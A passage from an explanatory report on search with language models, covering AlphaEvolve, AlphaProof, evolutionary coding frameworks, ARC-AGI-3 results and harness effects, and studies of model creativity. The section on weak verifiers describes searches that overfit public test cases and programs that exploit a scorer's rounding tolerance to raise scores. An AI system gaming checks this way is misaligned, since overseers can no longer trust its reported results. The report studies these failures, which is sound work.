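Comparing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve suggests that better intuition can replace some of the search. FunSearch evolved functions of at most 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples, and tests with different models showed that it improves as the underlying model does. AlphaEvolve also differs in other ways, such as its richer prompts, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the stronger model.

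### Searching for proofs

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applies AlphaGo Zero's method to proofs in Lean. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a command, called a tactic, that changes it. Suppose the goal is to show that a + b is even when a and b are. One tactic writes a as 2m and b as 2n, so the goal becomes showing that 2m + 2n is even. The next tactic has to supply an expression for half of that sum. If it supplies m + n, only simple algebra remains. Lean would also accept m − n, but the remaining equation would then be false in general, and the search would have to go back and try a different step.

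Lean checks each tactic, but it can't measure how promising an unfinished proof is. AlphaProof uses a network to estimate that, as AlphaGo Zero does for Go positions. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split one goal into several. Proof by induction, for instance, leaves a first case and a general step, and it succeeds only if the program can prove both. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

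Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, combined this with an evolutionary algorithm. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, the algorithm coordinates several language-model agents that work on a proof and can call AlphaProof as a tool. The system solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Lean rejects failed attempts automatically, but people still have to check that the Lean version of a problem means the same as the original.

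### How much does the search method matter?

These successes show that the whole arrangement works, but any of its parts could be responsible. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested which parts matter by removing them from an open framework similar to AlphaEvolve. On average, the full version got better results with fewer evaluations than either a simpler form of evolution or repeated prompting with the original program. In packing 26 circles into a square, the simpler evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version. Showing programs from other lines of descent to the model helped more than letting it refine a single line, and doing both worked best.

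Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, another open framework, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first method samples programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a random sample of the previous round's programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

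Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows four problems on which the methods differed. Higher is better in every row.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a square, with the largest total radius | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
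| Place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Find spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from its own white paper, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. On the sphere problem, none of the $20 methods came close to 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to build an answer to this problem from scratch instead of extending a known construction. Long refinement may pay off on such problems. The comparison also includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because repeating them all would have been expensive.

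Two other tests had similar results. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. In six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds did at least as well as AIDE, a framework designed for such competitions. Independent sampling did so in only two, so feedback from earlier programs seems to help in these competitions, even without selection by score.

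Many of the programs that the simple methods sample are themselves optimisers. For example, a program may test a large number of circle positions before returning one. The model supplies the idea for the search, and ordinary code carries it out. Repeated sampling can therefore succeed on a problem that requires a lot of search, as long as the model can write a suitable search program in one go.

This may also explain part of the disagreement with *CodeEvolve*, which tested a 30-billion-parameter open model, while Gideoni and colleagues sampled from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model writes a good program on the first try, evolution has less to improve. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Comparing results across studies is also difficult because search frameworks define tasks and procedures so differently, as Li (2025) found in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*.

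Gideoni and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger budgets. They cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems on budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports similar results. It compared evolutionary frameworks with harnesses that make the model follow the scientific method. On a held-out prediction test where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, plain OpenEvolve scored 0.862. Runs of CodeEvolve with and without scientist-like layers scored between 0.830 and 0.865.

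The wording of the problem made a bigger difference than the method. ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included an expert's hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, about twenty times the earlier improvement. Newell and Simon had suspected that insight comes from searching through representations of a problem, as with the chessboard and its missing corners, and in these experiments people still did that searching.

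### What evolution changes in a program

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs, of 100 rounds each, across four frameworks. The most common type of edit only adjusted numbers in the program, such as a step size. Edits that made the program faster, changed its overall design or added an outside software library were more likely to raise the score, but the models made them much less often.

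To find out how much of the progress came from tuning alone, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to test next. They allowed 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat evolution's best result by the end of the run. In one case, evolution had reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. This suggests that the model's useful contribution is often a new structure early in the run, and that methods using much less compute could make the remaining improvements.

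About 30% of the lines that the models added exactly copied lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which looks more like the repeated sums in the game of 24 than like sensible attempts to undo bad changes. A harness's memory holds every deleted line, but this helps only if the harness puts the relevant ones into the prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what it has already deleted.

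They also reran each prompt behind 36 record-breaking programs ten times. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals and typically scored 76% as high. The records were therefore partly due to luck, but the prompts, which included earlier programs, made a fairly good result likely.

No selection rule can help much if the model's proposals don't improve the score. In *Searching with Intuition*, a master's-level study at MIT, Kaashoek (2025) had language models edit texts to raise scores that varied in how intuitive they were. For example, a model usually has an intuition for how to make a review more cheerful, but probably not for how to raise a score calculated from an arbitrary pattern of letters. Success depended on the model's intuition for the objective and on whether the objective matched what the model already tended to write. The model could sometimes work from the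 scores alone, without a description of the objective.

Kaashoek mostly used greedy search, which always continues from the best text so far, and derived conditions under which no other search method, including tree or population search, would do better. Failures under those conditions must occur because the model can't find edits that improve the text.

### When the verifier is weak

A search selects candidates by their scores, so the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 50 candidates each have a long-run accuracy of 50%, and the harness tests each on 100 questions. Their scores will typically vary by about five points around that figure, and the best of the 50 will score about 61% on average, although it is no better than the others.

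Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when they used search to design harnesses, which were short sequences of model calls for answering competition math problems. The winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new problems than on the problems used to select them. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, without any search, dropped only about five points and scored higher on the new problems. When the researchers retested the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing one, the search found a design about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

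A verifier can also be reliable but test the wrong thing. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues used, the harness had access only to the public test cases. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their public scores improved without a matching improvement on the contest's private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606.

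Some loopholes are in the scoring code. If a checker for circle packings tolerates tiny rounding errors, a program can score higher by letting all the circles overlap by the tolerated amount. AlphaEvolve avoids a similar problem in matrix multiplication by rounding every number to the nearest whole or half before the check, so a method that is only approximately correct fails.

AlphaEvolve cannot run without an automatic check. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, though they let a language model grade extra qualities such as simplicity. Yao and colleagues went further and had GPT-4 do all the judging during the search in a writing task. GPT-4 drafted several plans for a short passage and voted for the best. The tree search improved the results on this task too, but one of the two measures of quality also came from GPT-4. The other came from some of the researchers,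 who compared passages without knowing which method had produced them.

Writing a good verifier takes expert work that reports of a discovery can easily leave out. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to bring working code and their own performance measures. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the system's output.

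### Should the model only propose?

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and outside critics check it. Some critics test whether every action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal, while others judge matters of taste, such as whether the plan suits the user. The harness sends their objections back to the model, which tries again until every critic accepts the plan. An accepted plan is correct as long as the critics have a correct description of the task. The model can help people write that description, but the harness never relies on the model to verify a plan.

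In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue, based on such systems, that outside constraints make a model more creative within a narrow field, but that people supply the understanding in those constraints. Models need someone else to provide an equivalent of the taste that human creators use to choose among their ideas. The restated inequality and the months of work on AlphaEvolve's scoring rules support this view.

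Even the best models' plans still need outside checking, but models seem able to do more than propose them. A model's judgement can be good enough to decide what to try next without being good enough to certify the result. For example, GPT-4's rough ratings of unfinished games already improved its search greatly, though they were far from proofs.

### What has moved into the model since 2024

Much of what Tree of Thoughts did in outside code now happens in the chain of thought of reasoning models. Before such models existed, *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) used a language model to search for solutions to the game of 24 without any outside tools. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) proposed letting the model guide its own exploration instead of using a fixed procedure such as Monte Carlo tree search. In coding agents, the model usually decides for itself when to run the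 tests and what to change after reading the errors.

The harness has to test the model's results, because a model cannot find out by thinking alone whether Lean will accept a proof or how fast a program runs. The harness also provides memory beyond one context, runs parallel attempts and limits spending. It handles part of backtracking too, because a model can write that it is returning to an earlier idea, but if it has changed files in the meantime, the harness has to restore them.

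MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results* describes EnCompass, a system that takes a whole agent program back to an earlier point and tries again when a language model makes a mistake. It can also copy the running program and pursue several attempts at once. This works only where the harness can copy everything that an attempt affects, such as the program's own variables and files.

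## Can agents explore an environment they have never seen?

Most of the problems in the earlier sections came with rules and a goal. A player of the 24 game knows which operations the rules allow and what counts as a solution, and can freely return to the original numbers. An agent in unfamiliar software, or in a game without instructions, first has to find out what its actions do and what it should aim for. It can learn this only by acting. Each action uses time or money, and the agent may not be able to undo a bad one. So it has to keep choosing between exploration (trying something new to learn what happens) and exploitation (using what has worked so far).

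### Two levers

The simplest version of this choice is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has two levers. The player knows from long experience that lever A pays one coin on half of all pulls. Lever B is new, and is equally likely to be a good lever that pays one coin on 80% of pulls or a bad one that pays one coin on 20%. If the player has only one pull left, both levers are worth half a coin on average, so the player gains nothing by choosing B over A.

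With 100 pulls left, a player who always pulls A collects about 50 coins. Suppose the player instead pulls B ten times and stays with it only if it pays at least six times. The player then collects about 79 coins if B is good and 47 if it is bad, or 63 on average. Exploration helps here because the player can use the result in the remaining 90 pulls.

A greedy player always pulls the lever with the best average so far. If B pays nothing on its first pull, its average is zero, and the greedy player never tries it again. This happens one time in five even when B is the better lever.

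Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave such problems, with several levers, to language models in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they had to learn from the prompt, which described the levers and the results so far. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 explored poorly without help. Only one set-up worked satisfactorily, with GPT-4 reasoning step by step from a prompt that summarized each lever's record instead of giving the raw history.

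Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined three reasons for such failures. Models were greedy, like the player above. They also had a frequency bias, tending to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt. Next-token training might be expected to produce this bias, since a pattern that has repeated many times in a text usually continues. Finally, models had a "knowing-doing gap", failing to act on knowledge they had.

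Schmied and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on the models' own chains of thought as their main remedy. In bandit problems and tic-tac-toe, it made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. They also tried older methods such as ε-greedy, which usually takes the best-known action but picks one at random with a small probability ε.

These experiments show that a model doesn't automatically learn to explore well from reading text, but they are poor evidence about current agents because the models they used are now far behind the strongest ones. More recent evidence comes from games in which the agent must also discover the rules.

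### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 such games, in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were sets of static puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from examples. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The player sees a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, takes an action and then sees the next grid. Language models receive the grid as text. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, players aren't told what the actions do, which object they control or how to win.

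One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might try each action to see what moves, walk into a guard to find out what happens, and guess from the layout where to go. A bad guess may end the game, but the player can restart the level. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the reset command is available at any time and counts as one action. It restarts only the current level, so the player keeps any completed levels.

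The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people:

`level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 115%`

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't finish scores 0%. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which cannot exceed 100%. An overall score of 30% could therefore come from an agent that takes about 1.8 times as many actions as people to finish every level, or from one that matches people on some levels and fails the rest.

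The scoring penalises blind trial and error but not reasoning, so an agent does best if it takes just enough actions to learn the rules and then searches for a plan in its reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in a 2025 preview, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 12.58%. It searched by brute force, trying only actions that changed the picture. In an interview with Tim Scarfe, its developers discuss why this method's performance collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency.

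The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for puzzle skill. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), now uses the upper median of the human action counts, which is easier to match.

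OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This doesn't contradict ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, because that statement isn't about a typical person's score.

### The scores of 2026

No leading model reached 1% at launch. Under the revised scoring, the best was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By the end of the year, the best score was 100%, although scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations.

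| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later models' Standard scores come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and their higher scores match those in ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't list the harness, but the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score like the others.

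The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even these scores are not perfectly comparable with the earliest ones, because ARC Prize changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that, because of the cost, it did not retest the six earlier models.

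Skill at stated puzzles doesn't guarantee success in an unfamiliar environment. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%.

The strongest models are also expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the test set still has the 55 games it had when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

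### Learning the rules, then searching

Astra's notes show how it used what it learned. In one game with arms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of the arms with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded where objects were and which controls moved them. Together, the notes formed a small model of the game that Astra could use to work out a sequence of actions before taking the first one.

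ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For tu93, Astra wrote a program to find paths through the maze, added others for combat and the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. A wrong prediction shows that the agent has misunderstood a rule and needs to explore further. Once its predictions are correct, ordinary code can search thousands of sequences of actions without taking any in the game.

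With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that recent models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. Before the launch, it had expected models to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved.

An agent can also save actions by guessing the rules from similar games in its training, which would be intuition rather than exploration. Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5 does this. ARC Prize credited its ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by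 Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Chase and Simon's chess master also did much worse on unfamiliar arrangements, though the master's skill on real positions was genuine. But the result means that a high score on a new game can overstate how well an agent would explore a less familiar one. Astra appeared six months after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to it.

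Researchers also disagree about what held the weaker models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the main difficulty is perceiving objects and shapes in a grid of numbers, and that planning matters less. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score seems to contradict the paper, because it suggests that the model could read the grid. However, a harness made for one game may specify what the model should look for, which would remove much of the perceptual problem. The test shows more clearly that hand-designed strategies don't transfer to new games.

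### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI argued for the importance of memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two problems in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the hypotheses and plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

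OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model's parameters stayed the same, but the harness no longer erased the working memory that a search in text depends on.

ARC Prize's results for Astra allow a more detailed comparison, because it tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

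| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. With maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 36 points, and with high effort it is 45. On the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, though Astra did worse with low effort than with none. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. This may be because much of the extra reasoning on the Standard harness goes into working out again what the model had already understood. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

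Neither organisation published separate scores for preserved reasoning and for compaction. The adapter still added more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that, at least for Astra, much of the gain comes from keeping an intact record of the game.

Memory doesn't explain everything, since Sol reached only 38.3% with both settings on, while Astra exceeded 96% with the adapter at every level of effort. The two results come from different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Astra must be much better than Sol at using its memory.

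OpenAI concludes that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings found in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under them. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

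Its co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. This distinction is sensible, because the 97.1% in the Duke test included people's knowledge of a particular game, whereas preserved reasoning contains only what the model has worked out. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with an open-source harness. That score is harder to interpret, because the harness's makers ran the test themselves and a harness outside the official tests can help in many ways besides memory.

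The adapter is the fairer test of whether agents can explore, because people also remember their thinking from one move to the next. The Standard harness also tests how well an agent decides what to write down, since it will forget the rest. The two skills don't always go together. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but is slightly behind with the adapter.

Other designs use memory differently. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the top paper prize in the 2026 ARC Prize competition for a system that gives a model the complete history of a game and lets it search that record with code. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for the best score with 72.56%, and winning systems in that contest had to run offline. Extra components don't always help. ARC Prize (2026) says that one of the winners of its first milestone prize got its best result with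 all of them switched off.

### What these games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games are closed-ended and deterministic. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so an agent can learn what that action does there by trying it once. In the bandit problem, an agent learns little from a single failure, and the hard part is deciding how many more times to pull the lever. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't show that current models have overcome the greediness that Schmied and colleagues found.

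Each level of the games has a hidden goal, but the game signals when the player reaches it. An agent that has to improve a company's website or find a promising research question gets no such signal, and may have to decide for itself what counts as success. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

Feedback in the games is also immediate, because each action produces a new picture. If an agent changes a shop's prices, the effect on customer loyalty may take months to appear, and by then the season, the competition and the agent's own later decisions will have affected loyalty too. The agent can't repeat the experiment often, and it can't work out which action made the difference even from a complete record of what it did.

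Finally, a mistake in ARC-AGI-3 wastes a few actions and may force a reset, so an agent can reasonably learn what a guard does by walking into it. An agent working on a company's live database can't safely learn what an unfamiliar command does by running it, because the command might erase the records. It would have to read the documentation, try the command on a copy, or ask someone. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model takes these precautions when they are needed, because its score counts a disastrous action the same as a harmless one.

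## Do language models produce new ideas or variations on familiar ones?

In ARC-AGI-3, the designers chose each game's actions and goal, so an agent can win without having an idea that is new to anyone else. Research and invention often require such ideas. Whether language models can supply them depends partly on what counts as new. Many researchers start from the work of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable.

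### Three kinds of creativity

Boden distinguished three forms of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. An example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", which connects spies and shoes through a word that fits both.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, meaning the rules and conventions of a field. Most science is of this kind, and so was AlphaGo's move 37, which was surprising but within the rules of Go.
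- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were inconceivable before. Composers did this when they wrote harmony without a tonal centre, and Einstein did it when he stopped treating gravity as a force.

Creativity can matter without being transformational. Boden pointed out that Nobel Prizes reward ingenious problem solving more than scientific revolutions. The boundaries between kinds of creativity are also vague, since one person may see a new field where another sees a new possibility within an old one.

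*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes between judging creativity by the product and judging it by the process. Judging by the product, they consider agents already creative in the combinational and exploratory senses. For example, GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics from a pattern in expressions it had simplified. They argue that agents can't yet transform a field, because a language model chooses each step by predicting what people would be likely to write, even when an agent is inventing its own tools.

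This argument is weaker than it looks, because a long series of likely steps can lead to an idea that nobody has had before. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models that further training has made less like human text. Reinforcement learning could do this, though the experiments described earlier suggest that it often keeps a model's output close to what the model already wrote. Franceschelli and Musolesi also concede that nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity.

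Creativity can also be judged by the process behind the work. Psychologists often describe this process as a loop in which a person generates responses, evaluates them and uses the results to generate better ones. This report defines search in nearly the same way, and a model in a harness can carry out this loop. The creativity researcher Mark Runco argues that a creator must also find its own problems and have its own reasons for solving them, so he calls the output of AI "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe reply that intent isn't necessary, and that it may not matter whether a theorem prover cares about the theorem. Someone who needs a proof or a medicine will probably agree, but the process still matters to them because it affects whether the system will succeed again on a less familiar problem.

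### Does next-token training favour familiar answers?

The way language models learn may make new combinations harder for them to find. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied this with four small tasks in which a program can check whether an output is valid and whether it copies the training data.

Two of the tasks imitate combinational creativity. In sibling discovery, each training example names two children and then their shared parent, all taken from a hidden graph. In the joke, these would be "shoes, spies, sneakers". The model has to produce new examples from the connections it has memorised. In triangle discovery, it has to name three nodes that are all connected to one another. The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. The model writes a scrambled list of edges that can be rearranged to form a circle in one task and a line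 in the other, and each new way of scrambling them counts as a new pattern.

The score for all four tasks is

`creativity = (number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (number of outputs)`

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 40 copy training examples and 10 are invalid. If the remaining 50 include only 20 distinct outputs, the model scores 20%.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training is short-sighted in these tasks. The easiest way to make up a sibling example is to choose a parent and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. When the model learns to predict the parent, both children are already in the text, so it only has to look up the parent they share. This is the Clever Hans shortcut from the star-graph experiments. The model therefore gets little practice at choosing a parent first and has to learn directly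 which children go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model can still learn this task, unlike the star-graph task, but it needs far more data.

To avoid the shortcut, the researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters partly to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without access to the earlier ones. Its creativity score rose on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks, mainly because it copied less from the training data. They also tested a small diffusion model, which starts from fully masked text and fills it in over several rounds. It scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size trained on next-token prediction. Predicting all the tokens at once helped small transformers much less, or not at all.

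The researchers also added randomness to the input, rather than relying only on the random choice of each token. They put a meaningless random string in front of each training example and gave the model new random strings during testing. The model then wrote varied and original examples even when the program always picked the most probable token. Without these strings, random picking produced almost nothing new in the Gemma model, because the model kept repeating itself. The researchers don't know why the strings work so well. They suggest that a random string lets the model settle on one idea at the start, whereas random picking forces it to keep considering several ideas as it writes.

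There is little evidence that any of this transfers to large models. When GPT-2 models were trained to predict several tokens at once, the larger ones wrote slightly more varied news summaries on one dataset but showed no consistent gain on another. The random strings require special training, and nobody knows whether they help with realistic text. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect the disadvantage of next-token training to shrink with more data.

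Some evidence from large models suggests otherwise. The last word of a rhyming couplet, like the parent in sibling discovery, is best chosen first. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it first, although its skill with language was based on next-token training. A reasoning model can also list possible punchlines in its chain of thought before it writes the joke. Nagarajan and colleagues make no claim about reasoning models, but they doubt that writing ideas out is an efficient way to search when there are too many candidates to list. The number of candidates would be a serious problem for a model that listed them blindly, but less so for one with good intuition about which to consider.

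### How varied are models' scientific ideas?

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on real research questions. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a model extract the puzzle behind each one and some background. A puzzle might be why borrowers repay more reliably when a lender makes a whole group responsible for each loan. The researchers removed passages that gave away the paper's own hypothesis, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses.

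The 19 models without written reasoning tended to propose similar ideas. The reasoning models covered a wider range and differed more from one another, though the study found no robust difference between their range and that of the human scientists. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because companies now use similar architectures, training methods and data.

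The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or no difference. In the lending example, a null hypothesis might be that group responsibility makes no difference once lenders have chosen reliable borrowers. The paper's abstract states that no model proposed null hypotheses spontaneously, but its detailed results show that models occasionally did, though less often than scientists, who also do so infrequently. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, because journals favour positive findings and many failed experiments are never published. A model trained on few reports of failed experiments has less evidence for ruling ideas out.

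All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest reasoning models may behave differently. The software that detected null hypotheses looked for explicit wording such as "no effect", so it could miss a claim that only implied this.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended prompts and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. It counted two answers as converging if their similarity score, calculated from numerical representations of the texts, was above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt share a subject and therefore look similar even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to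 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8.

The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed the threshold two to three times as often. Their shared subject might therefore account for a third to a half of the apparent convergence, and the rest could be real repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, but they don't claim to settle the question. Bao and colleagues also used numerical representations to measure similarity, but their comparison is less open to this objection because all the models worked on the same puzzles.

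If the repetition is real, repeated attempts are less useful. A harness that collects 100 proposals explores very little if most of them express the same idea, and switching to another company's model may not help much.

### What ratings of ideas cannot show

Bao and colleagues also invited the papers' authors to judge the models' hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 complete sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Average ratings were in the middle of the scale in every field, and lowest in social science.

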